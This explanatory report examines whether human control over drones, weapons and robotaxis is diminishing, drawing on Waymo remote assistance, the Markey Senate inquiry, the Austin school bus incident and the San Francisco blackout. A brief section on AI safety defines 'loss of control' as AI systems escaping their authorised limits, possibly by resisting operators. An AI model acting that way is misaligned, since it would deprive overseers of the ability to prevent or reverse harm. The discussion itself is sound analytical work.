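# Is human control over robots, drones and self-driving vehicles already diminishing?

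## What does it mean to control a machine, and to lose control of it?

An autonomous machine carries out some or all of a task without a person choosing each of its actions. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that steer themselves onto a target and warehouse robots that plan their own routes, as well as much older devices such as automatic lifts and the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Autonomy is the share of the task that the machine performs. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how soldiers work with robots, notes that most writers now treat autonomy as a spectrum.

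As these machines have spread, some writers have concluded that people are already losing control of them. This claim is clearest in the debate on weapons. Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, quotes the political scientist Ingvild Bode, who argues that when AI takes over much of the assessment in an air defence system, the human operator becomes "a passive supervisor rather than an active controller". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer, wrote in an article that Asia Times republished in 2026 that events in Ukraine had strengthened concerns about "a slide towards weapons with full autonomy", which they described as "well underway". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) is more careful, warning of a "potential loss of human control over the use of force".

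Concern about control of driverless cars often leads to demands for rules. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that a proposed city ordinance would put paid human "safety monitors" inside the cars. Krueger (2026) makes a similar claim in *Rogue AI is already here* about software agents, which have no wheels or weapons.

These people do not all mean the same thing by control. Bode means what an officer at a console can understand and decide within seconds, while the Minneapolis proposal is about having somebody in the car. In a joint statement that PBS reported in August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross warned of "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems". That is a different claim, because a machine can take over more of a task without people losing control of it. These meanings need to be separated before anyone can test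 whether control is shrinking.

### Four kinds of control

*Direct control* means that a person chooses the machine's actions as they happen, as a driver does with a steering wheel. *Ability to intervene* means only that a person can notice a problem and stop or redirect the machine in time to prevent harm. *Conformity to human purposes* means that the machine's behaviour follows the reasons, rules and instructions that people want it to follow, whether or not anyone is operating it. *Institutional control* is the power of owners, commanders, regulators and courts to correct, restrict or withdraw machines. They often act months after the event, but they can change a whole fleet at once.

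In an ordinary passenger lift, some of these kinds of control are strong and others are weak or absent. Early lifts had an attendant who worked the car with a lever. A modern lift has no operator, so direct control is gone. The rider presses a number, and the controller sets when the car starts, how fast it travels and which caller it collects first. Riders keep some ability to intervene, through a stop button and an alarm. Conformity is high, since the lift goes to the floors its riders ask for. But when a fire alarm sounds, many lifts stop responding to the riders' buttons and return to a set floor, because the people who write building codes put safety ahead of the riders' choice of floor. Institutional control is the strongest, because inspectors examine the lift on a schedule and can shut it down, and the owner may have to answer in court for an accident.

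One kind of control over a machine can make up for the absence of another, but only for some purposes, and one has to check which. Hardly anyone would say that humanity has lost control of lifts, although a researcher who counted only attendants would have to report a total loss. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count only inspections, which do nothing for a rider stuck between floors when nobody answers the alarm.

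### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. A person is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for approval of each action, *on the loop* if it acts by itself while the person supervises and can veto, and *out of the loop* if the person neither approves nor supervises. These labels apply to particular actions, not to the whole machine. A passenger in a driverless taxi is in the loop for choosing the destination but out of the loop for braking.

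The differences between the labels are smaller than they look. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that British naval ships carry against missiles. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision once a crew has activated its automatic mode. A sailor who watches the display and has time to switch the gun off is on the loop. If the missile is three seconds away, the same sailor has the authority to stop the gun but not enough time to do it. The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense. As Hepworth and colleagues report it, the test is whether the weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This test does not separate the two cases, because it leaves open whether people could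 still stop the weapon.

Keeping a person in the loop is often a weak safeguard, even though it sounds like the safest arrangement. The air defence supervisors described in Ruigrok's article are in the loop because they must approve or reject each target the system proposes. Bode points out that they sometimes have as little as ten seconds, which is too short to check independently that the system has identified the target correctly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes two ways in which a person's control can fall short. The person may influence some part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack the information and options to do anything except press a button when a light comes on. An attentive supervisor with a minute to spare and a working veto has more control than that, even though supervising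 sounds like less control than approving each target.

### The SAE levels

Road vehicles have their own scale, the J3016 standard published by SAE International, an engineering association. It runs from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving the vehicle does.

| Level | What the vehicle does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | The driver, who does all the driving |
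| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver, all the time |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | The driver, all the time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Nobody while the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, such as one city, and brings itself to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nobody, inside those limits |
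| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Nobody |

The safe stop at Level 4 is called the *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue safely. The big change on the scale comes at Level 3, where the system takes over watching the road. Up to Level 2, the driver must supervise continuously, even when there is little steering or braking to do. Most driving automation on sale is at Level 2 (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*). Most people who say their car "drives itself" therefore still have a duty to supervise it.

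A vehicle's automation level describes what the maker designed the system to do, not how well it does it, so a Level 4 taxi can still drive poorly. A higher level means more autonomy and less direct control by the occupant, almost by definition. The level does not determine whether the car obeys a red light or whether a regulator can take it off the road.

### Meaningful human control

So an officer may approve every shot and still control very little, while a lift may do just what people want with nobody operating it. The concept of *meaningful human control* is an attempt to explain this difference. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaigning organisation. Within a year it had become a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats found it easier to agree that they wanted meaningful human control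 than to define it. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered them a theory.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their account of control from the philosophy of free will. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the mental process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone across the street in need of help, and knows he ought to go, but cannot make himself leave the house, fails the first requirement. Someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which a commander or driver acts, and apply both requirements to the person and machine together.

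The first becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. "Respond" is used here in a sense that comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a targeting system reports whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact if it would report children whenever they were there, and only then. The system must therefore be right in the actual case and also have been right had things been different. A well-known image classifier failed this test. It separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies with great success, but it did so using the background, since most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The system must track moral reasons as well as facts, so if the commander's moral reasons changed, its behaviour would have to change with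 them.

This differs greatly from control as engineers have usually understood it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts classical control theory, which concerns the causal link between a controller and a machine, with tracking, which concerns whether the machine's behaviour aligns with the controller's reasons and changes with them. In the terms used above, tracking is a demanding form of conformity to human purposes that covers situations that have not yet arisen.

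The tracking condition requires only that the purposes a machine serves be human, so they may belong to designers or legislators as well as to the person on the spot. A car should obey the traffic rules that society has set, and some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private reading of them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger who wants to be home in time for the football. The car should take him there, but without cornering at high speed or running the stop sign that local drivers ignore. Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, and distal reasons, which are further from the act and broader. A system can follow every proximal reason and still fail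 the distal ones, as a car would if it carried out each of its passenger's instructions and so helped to jam the city centre.

The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. Responsibility can rest on an earlier decision. People blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was in no state to make decisions at the time, because he drank when he knew he would drive. With machines, responsibility can also rest on earlier decisions by other people, such as an engineer or whoever approved the system for use.

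A single person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that they are answerable, but they have little training and overrate the weapon. No one satisfies the condition, even though no one intends any misuse. After an Uber test car killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018, people asked whether the safety driver, the engineers, the legislators or the company was to blame. Kozlovski argues that designating the safety driver as responsible in advance would not be enough to achieve tracing. The driver must also have the training and capacity for the role, and the system must make it feasible to carry out.

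Neither condition requires a person at the controls. In the debate over weapons, some critics, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replied that commanders can exercise control earlier, by completing a proper targeting procedure before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the controller need not be close to the act in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because before launch a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering, the likely presence of civilians and much else.

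Their theory also allows a machine to be under meaningful human control while it does something terrible. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and sends it anyway because that suits her plan, the weapon's behavior tracks her reasons and the attack traces back to her. She has committed a crime without losing control of the weapon.

### Can anyone measure it?

Critics object that the concept is too vague to serve as a standard. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition and no place yet in international humanitarian law, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, which is hardly more precise. Kozlovski, who is sympathetic to the theory, finds gaps in it. It deliberately leaves open whether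 someone who "understands" a system must know its inner logic or only be able to predict its usual behaviour, so that the theory can fit different settings. He adds that reasons, once weighed, sometimes don't favour any single course of action, and it is then unclear what a system would have to do to track them.

Hepworth and colleagues raise a different objection, that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", in which a person sets the aim and the limits and the machine works out the rest. Their objection is fair against anyone who wants a human decision before every shot, but it doesn't apply to the Delft account, which allows the human decision to come well before the act.

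The best reply to the charge that control is too vague a concept is to test its parts separately instead of giving it a single score. *Meaningful human control* (2021) aims to turn tracking and tracing into properties that developers can act on. For partly automated cars, researchers have divided tracking by type of reason. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, lists moral reasons such as respecting regulations, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. If the driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the system passes that test when it makes a lane change the driver would call smooth. Anyone can check this without first defining control.

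George and colleagues put 24 drivers in a simulator and had them overtake slower traffic on a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, with a steering wheel and no pedals. In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and only the driver could prevent the crash. In half of these runs, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel at the same time. In the others, the software stopped steering whenever the driver pushed against it with more than a slight force, and resumed after the driver let go. After each run, the drivers rated, from 1 to 10, separate statements about properties of meaningful human control, such as whether they had had sufficient control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they had felt responsible. The researchers compared the ratings with the forces on the wheel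 and found that the more the driver's steering had conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions.

The researchers present this small result as preliminary evidence for the method, not as facts about drivers in general. The drivers were all young and came from the student and research community at Delft. The ratings measure how much control people felt they had, and a driver can feel in control of a car that is about to hit a motorcyclist. Still, the experiment shows that the parts can be measured one at a time, which may be enough to judge whether control is declining. It doesn't resolve Kozlovski's hard cases, where the reasons do not settle what to do, but a car that runs a red light without an emergency is not a hard case.

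### Loss of control in AI safety

In AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, "loss of control" means something more drastic than a missed veto or a car that ignores a command. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define it as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted results. A driverless taxi that blocks a junction until a technician drives it away doesn't meet this definition, because the company regains control of it. In the strict sense, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, whether because the systems resist or because people have stopped overseeing them. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* also counts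 losses that are "localized and reversible", which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that no dependable way back exists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote their definition for general-purpose AI, chiefly large language models and the agents that developers build on them. Using the same phrase for taxis and drones doesn't show whether the definition fits them, which still has to be investigated.

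### What would count as a decline

Control is diminishing only if people had more of it before. Showing this requires specifying the kind of control, establishing a baseline, and measuring the trend since then.

Many arguments about control go wrong because they start from the wrong baseline. A drone that steers itself through the last seconds of its flight looks like a sharp break compared with a soldier with a rifle. It looks less new compared with automated air defences such as the Phalanx, which British forces have relied on for decades. The fair comparison for self-driving cars is with human drivers, who also run red lights and whose faults cannot be corrected all at once, as a fleet's can be with a software recall.

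Showing a trend in human control requires at least two measurements made in the same way. A single incident proves only that a failure can happen. Counts of incidents also mislead when the number of machines is growing, because a fleet ten times larger may well block more junctions even if each car blocks them less often. The measures that matter are the rate of incidents per mile or per mission and whether people could step in when something went wrong.

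A claim about control should specify which of the four kinds it concerns, because one can increase while another decreases. It should also specify the machine. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey military systems and conclude that a criticism of one type will not always transfer to another, so a finding about air defence crews may not apply to self-driving taxis. If Minneapolis passed its ordinance, the city would be using institutional control to restore some ability to intervene in cars, even though nobody drives them.

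*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021) presents research by Bode and Tom Watts on 28 air defence systems. They concluded that decades of developing, testing and using such systems had "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in specific situations where militaries use force. That claim has roughly the right form, because it specifies a kind of control, a class of machine and a direction over time. Bode's proposed mechanism is that, through long use, militaries have come to treat a certain division of labour between person and machine as appropriate, without any government having openly argued for it. The study is weak on measurement, because its catalogue of systems is qualitative and it draws heavily on well-known failures. Those failures can show how a crew loses control of a decision, but not how often this happens or whether it was less common thirty years ago.

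## Who controls a robotaxi when nobody sits behind the wheel?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a set area, with the driver's seat empty or missing. It is Level 4 on the SAE scale, so nobody in the car has direct control. Waymo, a sister company of Google and the largest American operator, provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

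Robotaxis still get help from people in offices, some of them in another country, who answer questions that the car's software sends when a situation is ambiguous. The industry calls this *remote assistance*, and companies disagree about what to compare it to. Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how the work is done. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likened the assistants at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's head of operations rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers in his reply, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish and Waymo's assistants do not follow any particular car.

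### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern that may close a lane or only shift it sideways. The car's software sends a pool of remote agents a narrow question about which lane the cones close, and Waymo's system passes it to a free agent certified for that type of request. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

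Waymo told Markey that agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving or waiting as it works on the problem. In the vast majority of cases, Waymo says, it resolves the question before the agent replies. If the agent replies first, the software treats the answer as information it can use or reject. The agent then returns to the pool, and the next question may come from a different city.

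Besides answering the software's questions, an agent can request a particular lane or draw a path for the software to consider. In one of Waymo's examples, a truck needs to get through a narrow, blocked street, and the agent guides the car to make room by using a private driveway, which the software would normally avoid. In another, the software delays a proposed move because a cyclist is about to enter the path, then carries it out once the road is clear. Agents also check whether a car is empty or needs cleaning. If the software finds no safe way forward, it stops the car, and if the car can't get going again, Waymo sends somebody to retrieve it manually.

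For most of a trip, every agent is out of the loop. When a request arrives, one agent comes partly into it for a few seconds, so none of the loop labels fits the role exactly.

A remote agent usually looks at the camera feed only when the software requests help, which limits the agent's ability to intervene. If the software misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and the agent has no reason to open the feed. Tesla wrote to Markey that its staff cannot connect to a car at will, although either a passenger or the software can call them. Staff at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitor the fleet but give guidance only when the software requests it. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) drew attention to the limits of this arrangement when a car or the public around it needs urgent intervention.

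When Waymo's software detects a collision, it alerts staff and pulls the car over, whether or not anybody confirms the collision. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, when a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan helped only after the impact, by calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb. The student had minor injuries.

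### Remote driving

*Remote driving* is a different job, in which a person away from the car steers or moves it directly. Several of the companies have designed their systems to make this impossible. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its staff cannot access the speed, braking or steering controls.

Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort, once they have run out of other options such as nudging it a short distance forwards or backwards, restarting its systems or changing its route. The car must be stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph when they take over, and the software caps their speed at 10 mph. Tesla says direct control lets staff promptly move a car stuck in a bad position, without waiting for a technician or the emergency services.

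Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving. It also described a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward out of the lane at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Waymo doesn't count it as remote driving, but an agent who uses it is moving the car directly, if only for a few metres.

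Both companies keep the speeds low, which makes sense because pictures take time to reach the operator and commands take time to come back. If a picture arrives 300 milliseconds late, a car going 10 mph has moved about 1.3 metres by the time the operator sees it, while a car going 65 mph has moved nearly 9 metres, about two car lengths.

### What the companies told the Senate

Markey's staff drew the replies together in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. He had put 14 questions to each of the seven companies, on matters such as where the assistants work, what qualifications they hold, how long signals take and how often people help. Together with some follow-up answers, the replies give this picture:

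| Company | One-way signal delay | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff abroad | Only with the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |

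Markey's office treats the variation in these delays as a safety problem and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote *assistance* dangerous. The network accounts for the smaller part of the wait. A person needs seconds to look at the scene and type an answer, so the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work, adds little. Advice can be out of date when it arrives, but mostly because people are slow. Tesla's delay would matter most, since its staff may drive the cars themselves, but Tesla did not give a figure.

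The office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo replied that it trains them on local US road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to a team in the United States. A regulator could reasonably check whether that training is as good as a US driving test.

None of the seven companies would say how often people help their cars remotely. Waymo said only that requests per mile had fallen "materially" over time, and called the numbers a trade secret. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 per cent now, but these shares don't show how often the interactions happen. May Mobility argued that companies measure remote help so differently that the figures could mislead. That argument has some merit, because a glance at a dirty back seat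 and a new route around a fire engine may each count as one session. But a regulator could fix that by defining the categories, so the problem doesn't justify withholding the figures.

### How many cars for each person?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week (70 × 168), so there are about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent works.

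Nobody can drive 340 miles through city traffic in an hour, so these figures rule out the suspicion that Waymo's agents secretly steer the cars. They are much less useful for estimating how often agents help. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, which is a guess, an agent who never paused could answer 120 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles the cars drive. The real rate may be a small fraction of that.

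The ratio leaves out other things too. Some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked. If the moving ones average 15 mph, again an assumption, it takes about 23 cars to drive 340 miles in an hour, so each agent is responsible for about 23 cars on the road rather than 43. But fewer than 70 agents are free for any particular problem, because the 70 include the team that deals with police, tow trucks and crashes, and agents may handle only the types of request they are certified for. The count excludes the crews who retrieve stranded cars. Miles also don't measure service to passengers, since Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no one. And an average doesn't show the hours when many cars send requests at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

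*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, up from February. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover 57 to 64 cars. Waymo would need roughly 93 to 105 agents to keep the February ratio.

Companies usually begin testing with a safety driver in every car, who watches the road the whole time and can brake at once. A remote agent, by contrast, covers dozens of cars without continuously watching any of them. Waymo still uses safety drivers where it has to. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, Nusca reports.

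The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise, the robotaxi company General Motors used to run, had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers stepped in to help every two and a half to five miles. The staffing figure covers the whole operation, so it is not comparable with Waymo's 70 agents. The rate of help is more valuable because all seven companies refused to give Markey theirs.

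### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events in an Austin incident on 12 January 2026 that tests that assurance.

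Just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

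A human mistake seems a more probable cause than a missing US licence or a slow connection that delivered outdated pictures, the two possibilities Markey's office asks about. Neither of those is likely, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the bus was standing still with its lights on, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have looked the same. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account is preliminary.

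The incident shows a limit to the companies' assurance. Software can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as Waymo's did when it waited for the cyclist. It has much less to check an answer against when it asked because the scene was ambiguous, and there would be no point in asking if it accepted only answers that matched its existing conclusion. So the assurance is fairly credible for advice that would cause a collision, but weak for advice about what a signal means or what the law requires. Waymo could have designed the software so that a "yes" from an agent keeps the car stopped but a "no" cannot release it. That would have prevented this error, but it would also have left cars stuck behind parked buses whose lights were off.

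In this case, involving a person moved the car's behaviour further from what people want, because the car had obeyed the law until someone responded to its query. In fairness to that person, five human drivers also passed the bus, and they had a direct view of it.

One case can't show how often agents give wrong answers, or how often software rejects them. The companies log every session, so they could work out both numbers. They have published neither. (The other incidents with school buses, and the recall that followed, belong with the record on traffic rules.)

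### Cars with no wheel to take

Tesla has gone furthest in removing the means of direct control. On 3 September 2026 it opened a service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, and US regulators began an audit within hours (Ian from GCEV, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab drops wheel, pedals and mirrors*). The Cybercab now also operates in Dallas, and Tesla plans to start in Miami on 10 December (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). An outside tracker counts more than 1,300 vehicles in Tesla's robotaxi fleet, including ordinary Model Y cars.

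In September, Tesla announced one million *unsupervised* miles, as Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In December it announced ten million *autonomous* miles, but Kothari notes that these may include miles with a human supervisor. The two figures therefore do not show that driverless travel grew tenfold in three months.

Zoox also builds a robotaxi without manual controls. The car runs under a demonstration exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In June 2026 Zoox was still waiting for the further exemption it needs to operate commercially (Hawkins, 2026, *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Baidu allows more remote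 driving than Waymo does. Its operators sit at desks with steering wheels and can take over a car through the mobile network.

American safety standards developed around human drivers, and many assume a steering wheel and a brake pedal. In June 2026, the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The cars would still need brakes. Hawkins adds that the proposal would change the braking tests and require brake warnings that every occupant can see.

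NHTSA has proposed changes to six standards, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, said recently that final rules would come soon, according to the Chinese news report *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (IT之家, 2026). Until then, the current rules apply. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla certified the Cybercab itself without seeking an exemption. It sent Tesla 21 questions, and the public version of Tesla's answer contains no information, as Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

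Removing the pedals and steering wheel matters less to passengers than to whoever has to move the car when its software can't continue. Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel, but passengers are not supposed to touch it. If one gets stranded, a Waymo employee can get in and drive it away. Nobody can drive a Cybercab that way, so it has to be towed or moved remotely. Removing the wheel may therefore make remote driving more important at Tesla, which won't disclose its signal delay. IT之家 reports that NHTSA is developing its first standard for testing how well automated systems drive, which would give the public more information about a driverless car than whether it has pedals.

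### Too many people, or too few?

Some critics conclude from these facts that robotaxis are less autonomous than their makers advertise, because hidden workers get them out of trouble. Senator Edward J. Markey said that "human workers still play a critical role with this technology" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Others conclude that a few dozen people for thousands of cars amounts to very little human control.

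Tesla is the strongest example of advertising ahead of the facts. It told Markey that it had operated a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but Kothari reports that those rides began under supervision. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running unsupervised until August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. However, the people Tesla did not mention were supervising the driving, not answering occasional questions as remote assistants do.

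The charge is harder to sustain against Waymo. A writer at Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, argues that remote advice is only information from a source the software treats as trustworthy, and that the software remains responsible for what it does with it. This seems right about the driving, since someone who asks a police officer which lane is open is still the one driving. But software cannot answer for a mistake, so the argument is wrong about responsibility, at least in the sense that the tracing condition requires. When a car passes a school bus on bad advice, the people who could answer for it are the agent and those at Waymo who decided how much weight the software should give the agent's advice.

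The second reading rests on the companies' own descriptions and is the better supported of the two. Compared with a taxi that has a driver, a robotaxi has lost almost all direct human control and most of the human ability to intervene in time. Waymo wrote that requests to its agents "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". The car relies on its software, and on the work people put into it beforehand, to prevent a crash. Institutional control remains, but no person is watching each car, ready to stop it.

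How far the first reading holds depends on how often the cars request help, which the companies do not disclose. If requests per mile are falling, as Waymo says, its cars are becoming more autonomous. Waymo expects to adjust its staffing to match, so each agent will probably cover more cars, which would ease one complaint but worsen the other. Markey has promised a bill that would include reporting requirements for remote assistance, and his office has asked NHTSA to investigate in the meantime.

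## What happens when a whole fleet needs human help at once?

About 70 remote agents can support 3,000 Waymo cars because the cars usually need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as a closed lane in Phoenix or a badly parked lorry in Austin. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the same problem for hundreds of cars that evening, and the agents could not keep up.

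### The San Francisco blackout

The blackout began with a fire at an electricity substation. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, said the outage started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). That was nearly a third of its customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said the software may also send a remote agent a request to confirm that the car can cross. For these requests, unlike most others, the car waited for the reply, so the agent was in the loop.

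Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon and reported no notable trouble in the first hours, but the city's records show a problem earlier than that account suggests. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments, says a Waymo car was blocking traffic when the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm. The firefighters had to move the car to make room for the units behind them.

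At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. It kept the service open, and at about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions.

The most serious delays came in the next hour. At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance, which came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, the city sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked the avenue anyway and held up a second unit. The dispatcher who called about it was still on hold at 5:53. By then the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine, the San Francisco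 Chronicle reported in an article that Mass Transit (2026) republished.

Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, but the city received most of its reports about stuck robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana wrote to the mayor that all the locations he had named were clear, and that crews had cleared them before 7 pm. Waymo resumed most of the service the next day.

### Counting the stops

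The utilities commission's standard measure is the "stoppage event", a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area for at least part of the time, and they had 1,593 such stops. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the others manually.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" in its account of a March 2026 hearing. That cannot be right if Waymo had only 829 cars there. Each car stopped nearly twice on average, and the authority appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with the filing, since 4 per cent of 1,593 stops is about 64.

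Even the correct number is a poor measure of the harm, because some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic, and a stop of just over two minutes counts the same as one of an hour. The city could judge the harm much better if it knew how long each stop lasted, but Waymo gives its detailed reports to the commission in confidence and declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

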